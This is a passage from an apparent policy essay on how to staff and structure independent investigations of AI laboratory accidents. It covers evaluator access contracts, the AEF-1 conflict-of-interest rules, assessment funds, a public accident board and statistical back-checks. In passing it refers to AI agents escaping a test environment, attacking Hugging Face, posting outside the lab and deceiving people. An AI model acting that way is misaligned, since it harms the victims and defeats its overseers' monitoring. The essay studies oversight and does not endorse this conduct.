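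*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access before a review begins, so that a developer cannot restrict it once the findings start to look bad. A laboratory and its assessors cannot arrange access for a particular accident in advance, but they could add a clause on accidents to a routine contract. The clause could give the assessors a copy of the accident logs within a day or two, before anyone at the laboratory decides which ones are relevant. The paper also warns that too much control by the developer over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence. Assessors who work only on the laboratory's laptops have this problem, since the laboratory may be able to read their draft criticisms.

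### Altman's pledge and Apollo's complaint

Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on September 12, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees.

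Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who remembers what happened to METR's technical contact in October might be afraid to raise a concern that way.

In reply, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use. The critics and Ahmad could both be right, since an assessor may see very sensitive material on a narrow subject. But a narrow subject suits a routine assessment better than an accident investigation, where nobody knows at the start which team's records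 will matter.

Apollo has since complained that its already narrow assignment became narrower. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought it might be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

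The complaint is some evidence that assessors will criticise a laboratory they depend on. Apollo made it public less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, with months of work inside the company still to come. But Apollo's contract specifically protects statements about the conditions of its work. Criticism of OpenAI's models or managers would have to get through the redaction process, and Apollo has not yet published a report that would test this.

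Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) probably explains why Apollo accepted a disappointing contract. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. An evaluator who refused to work inside the company until the terms were right would learn nothing about early development or those procedures and controls. Mowshowitz similarly welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but insisted that it did not fulfil Altman's pledge.

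### What the AI Evaluator Forum asks for

OpenAI is correct that no binding standard exists, but evaluators had already proposed one. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Two months before the pilot, it published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with signatories including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluators. The letter covers incidents of real-world harm as well as routine assessments. Transluce's pilot meets some of its conditions:

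| The forum's condition | Transluce's pilot with OpenAI |
|---|---|
| No payment or reward that depends on the findings | Met, since Transluce takes no payment |
| Access equal to that of senior staff doing similar work | Not met, by Transluce's own account |
| Redaction only for intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only for a limited time | OpenAI can ask to remove any non-public information |
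| Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | Transluce can reach a board committee, normally after going through OpenAI's staff |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Met across the four contracts |

The forum also asks companies to let evaluators say where they disagree with one another, which would be particularly useful after an accident. METR and Redwood wrote a single report, so readers never learned whether its three investigators disagreed.

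The letter asks evaluators to "disclose and mitigate" conflicts, and gives AEF-1, the forum's earlier standard, as an example of more detailed terms. The letter does not require cooling-off periods or specify which personal ties should disqualify an evaluator.

#### AEF-1's rules on conflicts

AEF-1 is a December 2025 standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce plans to use it, alongside its own independence policy, to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz as AEF-1's lead author and Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi among his co-authors. Stosz heads governance at Transluce, Foster works on policy at METR, and Nedungadi leads an engineering team at SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. The people who wrote the rules therefore work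 for organisations that follow them. They are unlikely to propose a rule that would exclude many of their organisations' own staff, although evaluators know best which rules are workable, and accountants also write much of their own ethics code.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes and criticises the main conflict rules. Section 2.2 requires that the "system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.4 requires that the "evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." The checklist question on employment covers staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

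The word "simultaneously" is the biggest weakness, because a person who resigned from the laboratory last week, or who has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission. Section 2.2 also covers only control by the company under evaluation, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaching the section, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares that OpenAI held.

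Bak-Coleman gives several real cases:

- One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The checklist in the report does not show this.
- A past consultant to OpenAI, who had contributed to its published safety document for GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.
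- Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the assessment.

None of these cases shows that anyone's judgment was biased. In the first case, Bak-Coleman's evidence links to METR's disclosures, so METR apparently told readers about the job talks even though the checklist question did not cover them. The general duty in section 2.4 could also cover all four ties. But it relies on people to recognise their own conflicts, and that approach worked badly on the Spanish promotion committees.

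A better checklist would ask evaluators about jobs, consulting and job discussions in the past four years. This would place little burden on the field and exclude nobody. Banning everyone who answered yes would exclude many people, since movement between laboratories and evaluators is so common. A simple middle option for people discussing a job is to move them to another project until the talks end. A cooling-off period after each assessment would go further by preventing assessors from accepting a job at the assessed laboratory for a year or so. Some good researchers might then decline to become assessors, because they see the work partly as a route into a laboratory.

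Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with laboratories using the prospect of future access to influence current evaluations. This is true, but no disclosure rule could, and the problem will remain as long as the laboratory decides which evaluators return.

### Access as a legal right

European law could remove part of that problem. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, draft rules would specify that this covers model weights, hosting infrastructure and "all levels of access granted to a provider's own employees".

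That is close to what Altman promised, except that it would not depend on OpenAI's consent. A reviewer working for the Commission would have less reason to soften a report to get invited back. But the draft mainly covers access to models, and a review of an accident also needs emails, internal messages and interviews.

The Commission would still have to decide whom to trust with the access. Its AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, and published the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission may have to choose from much the same people as the laboratories do. The office already pays METR for technical advice, for example.

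The companies tend to describe outside assessment more modestly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, writes that third-party assessments "may help to confirm or build confidence in safety claims" in appropriate contexts. An assessor confirming a claim can start with the company's own evidence. After an accident, at least one of the company's claims has probably proved false, so a reviewer needs to be able to look for evidence the company has not offered. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

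### Staffing proposals and their costs

Better contracts and disclosure rules don't settle who should do the reviewing. The proposals below come from AI policy and from the professions described earlier. No one has tried most of them after an AI accident, so the evidence comes largely from other fields.

#### A common fund that assigns reviewers

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropy is too unpredictable to support enough evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them. The proposal objects that safety claims now rely entirely on companies'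 own evaluations or on vendors the companies select.

The Gujarat trial supports such schemes only in combination with random assignment and back-checks. Central payment alone would change little for METR or Transluce, which already take no fees from OpenAI. They depend on the laboratories for access, and a fund could reduce that dependence only if the laboratories also had to accept whichever reviewer it sent.

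Reviewers' independence also depends on whether the companies can stop paying. Companies could leave a voluntary fund, or threaten to, after an embarrassing report, whereas the PCAOB's fee is compulsory. Collecting several years of contributions in advance would reduce this risk.

Random assignment works poorly with a small pool. Suppose two AI incident review teams are known to be sympathetic to a laboratory. If the laboratory chooses its own reviewer, it can pick one of them every time. A random draw from eight eligible teams would cut the chance of a sympathetic one to 25%, but a draw from three would cut it only to 67%.

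Embedded assessments reduce the number of eligible reviewers. If OpenAI had an accident next spring involving its training runs or its monitoring, a strict rule against self-review could exclude all four of its current assessors. Redwood would be eligible, but its former chief scientist now works for METR. A fund could pay one qualified team per laboratory to stay out of embedded work there, so that someone was always free to investigate. That team would be expensive to keep in reserve and slower to start than one that already knew the systems.

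The main drawback of any system that assigns reviewers is delay. METR and Redwood began work on the evening they agreed terms with OpenAI. A team that the laboratory had not chosen would first need security checks, equipment and legal agreements, and meanwhile logs might disappear and memories would fade. The fund could arrange most of this in advance by keeping a list of people whom every member laboratory had already cleared. But if laboratories could refuse clearance for reasons other than security, they would regain the power to choose their reviewers.

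#### A public accident board

A public board with the powers of the NTSB could start an investigation without the laboratory's permission, demand records, interview staff and publish its analysis. The laboratory could not call off the investigation. The board could also examine managers' decisions, which OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood left out.

The NTSB's history suggests two limits on such powers. Boeing failed to hand over a relevant study for three years despite them, and investigators cannot subpoena a document they don't know exists. A board for AI would need enough experts to know what to ask for. METR already competes with the laboratories for such people, and a government pay scale would make it harder for the board to recruit them. The board could borrow engineers from the companies, as the NTSB does, but it would need permanent staff who could tell when those engineers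 were leaving something out.

The second limit is political, as the recent removals at the NTSB and the PCAOB show. A government that wanted its country's AI labs to outcompete foreign ones might appoint a lenient board. Fixed terms and seats for both parties help only if courts enforce them.

A board would also be slow to create and perhaps slow to report. AI laboratories replace their models within months, so a careful report on a failure might arrive when the model no longer exists. The NTSB's practice of letting companies fix defects before the final report would help with urgent dangers. For less urgent problems, a board could publish the facts early and its analysis later, which would also let outsiders check the timeline before anyone drew conclusions from it.

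The NTSB's members vote in public, which is a problem for AI incidents because publicly discussing how a model escaped its test environment might help somebody repeat the escape. The board could hold part of a meeting in private, but the public would then have to trust it in the same way they have to trust OpenAI when it redacts a report.

#### Insiders for facts, outsiders for judgment

Organisers can restrict what people with ties do instead of excluding them. Besides the NTSB's party system, Bak-Coleman describes the approach the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use when writing treatment guidelines. A panellist with a relevant tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. Ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion also count as relevant.

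This keeps the panellist's knowledge available but lets the panellist persuade everyone else before the vote. The Swedish grant committees were stricter about scoring, and their remaining members still seem to have favoured a colleague's associates. An AI review could be stricter still by having former employees of the laboratory write down how its test environments and monitoring work, answer written questions, and leave before the team discusses anyone's conduct. The team could publish the questions and answers so that readers could see what it learned from whom.

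The division works only if someone without ties to the lab decides which facts to collect. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts left out most of the relevant activity, and the reviewers could measure how much was missing only because they also had the agents' message board.

The main drawback is the time this takes, as the Long-Term Future Fund's debate about recusal suggested. Explaining every system would take too long, but the outsiders could list a few decisions, such as the decision to restart the tests, and ask the insiders to explain what affected each one. A team with six days on site, as METR and Redwood had, could perhaps handle two or three decisions this way.

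#### Panels with opposed ties

Goodfire's link to Anthropic can also be an advantage. A reviewer whose investor competes with OpenAI has no obvious financial reason to be lenient towards OpenAI, and might offset any bias in a colleague who hopes to work there. The votes of FDA advisers with ties to competing drug companies offer some support for this.

OpenAI accepted Goodfire even though Anthropic had invested in it. This suggests that laboratories will not always refuse to show their secrets to a rival's associate, at least when the rival is only an investor. OpenAI would probably be less willing to admit a current Anthropic employee. A former employee of a rival might be acceptable to both sides if they no longer held shares in it and owed the panel a duty of confidentiality.

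Opposed ties also have to be roughly equal in strength to cancel out. If one reviewer rates a failure one point too mildly and another rates it two points too harshly, their average is still half a point too harsh. Nobody can measure these biases in advance, so organisers who pair a friend of the laboratory with a critic are guessing that the two will balance. The two reviewers might also disagree and publish a vague compromise that neither believes, which would be less informative than separate statements.

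Rival labs may also share an interest in blaming an accident on one bad test, much as Boeing and United both had an interest in keeping quiet about the second 737. A panel reviewing an AI accident would need someone from outside the industry to counter that shared interest.

The victim of an incident is one candidate for reviewer. RAND's study director objected to admitting victims' families to NTSB investigations because of their lack of technical expertise and concern about lawsuits. The first objection hardly applies to a victim like Hugging Face, which had its own logs and hired forensic specialists. The second still applies, because a company that may sue OpenAI should not help decide whether OpenAI was negligent. A victim could supply evidence, comment on the draft and publish its objections without sitting on the panel.

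#### Safety engineers from other industries

People who investigate accidents in aviation, medicine or chemical plants usually have no friends at the AI lab and no prospect of a job there. They couldn't have interpreted a thousand agents' reasoning, but some of the most important questions about the Hugging Face attack don't require that. An investigator from another industry could ask the kinds of questions that are ordinary after a refinery explosion, such as why an on-call team decided a test did not need to be stopped, who had the authority to overrule the team, and whether the people who restarted the tests knew about the earlier alert.

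If experts are harsher about work in their own area, as the medical school experiment suggested, engineers from elsewhere could be too easily satisfied on technical points. They might accept the claim that no monitor could have caught the agents sooner, because they do not know what other laboratories' monitors can do. A specialist on the team could help them judge such claims, as Ride may have helped Feynman on the Challenger commission.

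Their habits could also mislead them, because an engineer used to valves and rudders may expect a part to fail the same way each time, whereas an AI agent may behave differently when it repeats the same test. A few weeks of training before any accident would help, and a fund or public board could organise it. For a team of six, two such engineers reviewing management's decisions alongside four AI specialists seems a reasonable start, although no study has tested that ratio.

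Medical and aviation investigators also bring a bias of their own. Many believe that reports should avoid blaming individuals, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. This view is reasonable and has worked well in aviation, but it could also protect a laboratory's managers from criticism. Reviewers can avoid blaming individuals and still report that the managers' decision was bad.

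#### Investigators with no contract

Some investigators never ask the laboratory for anything. The researchers who found the agents' posts on an abandoned German website did not have to negotiate redactions or worry about losing a future visit.

Their method works only when an AI system leaves traces outside the laboratory, in public posts, on a victim's servers or in a hosting company's records. For example, no outsider could have learned about OpenAI's outage on July 4 before OpenAI described it. People working only from public traces can also misidentify who left them, since anyone can write a post claiming to be an OpenAI agent.

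Commissioning bodies could, at little cost, pay a small team to collect evidence from outside the laboratory while another team works inside, and keep the two apart until both have written down their findings. If the outside team found activity missing from the laboratory's logs, the inside team would know that its data were incomplete. The outside team would not need confidential information, so it could include people whom the laboratory would never approve.

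#### Back-checks

How much a back-check has to cover depends on how common errors are. If the first reviewer got a share p of items wrong, and the second checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of items wrong | 20 checked | 60 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |

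These figures apply only if the second reviewer recognises every error. A small sample is enough to expose a reviewer who regularly describes an agent's deception as harmless, but a single crucial omission is much harder to catch. If one transcript out of 1,200 shows that a manager knew about the attack, a random sample of 300 has only a 25% chance of including it.

The length of the transcripts also limits what people can check. A million tokens is about 750,000 words of ordinary English, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Sixty transcripts of that length would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's working time. Checking individual statements in the report against the passages that support them would be more practical. At half an hour each, 60 statements would take 30 hours. The second reviewer should also choose some passages that the report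 does not mention, because checking only the report's statements would not reveal what it left out.

AI could do some of this reading, but a second reviewer using the same model as the first would probably repeat its mistakes, as GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have done when it checked its own work in the Hugging Face review. A different company's model should do the check if the lab allows it, and people should do it otherwise.

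A back-check gives more outsiders access to confidential material, and laboratories will resist that, as Anthropic did when the parliamentary committee wanted METR's full assessment. The second reviewer could use the same secure room and equipment as the first, so one or two more people would have access but there would be no new copies of the data. It would be harder, in a small field, to find someone who was not a friend of the first reviewer. But checking whether a quotation matches a transcript takes patience more than rare expertise, so an engineering college or a security firm could provide the second reviewer, as colleges did in Gujarat.

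Judgments about conduct are different, because two competent people may disagree about whether a manager was careless without either making an error. A second reviewer could write a separate opinion on that question before reading the first. The publisher could then print both opinions on facing pages so readers can compare them directly, which helped in Cain and colleagues' experiment.
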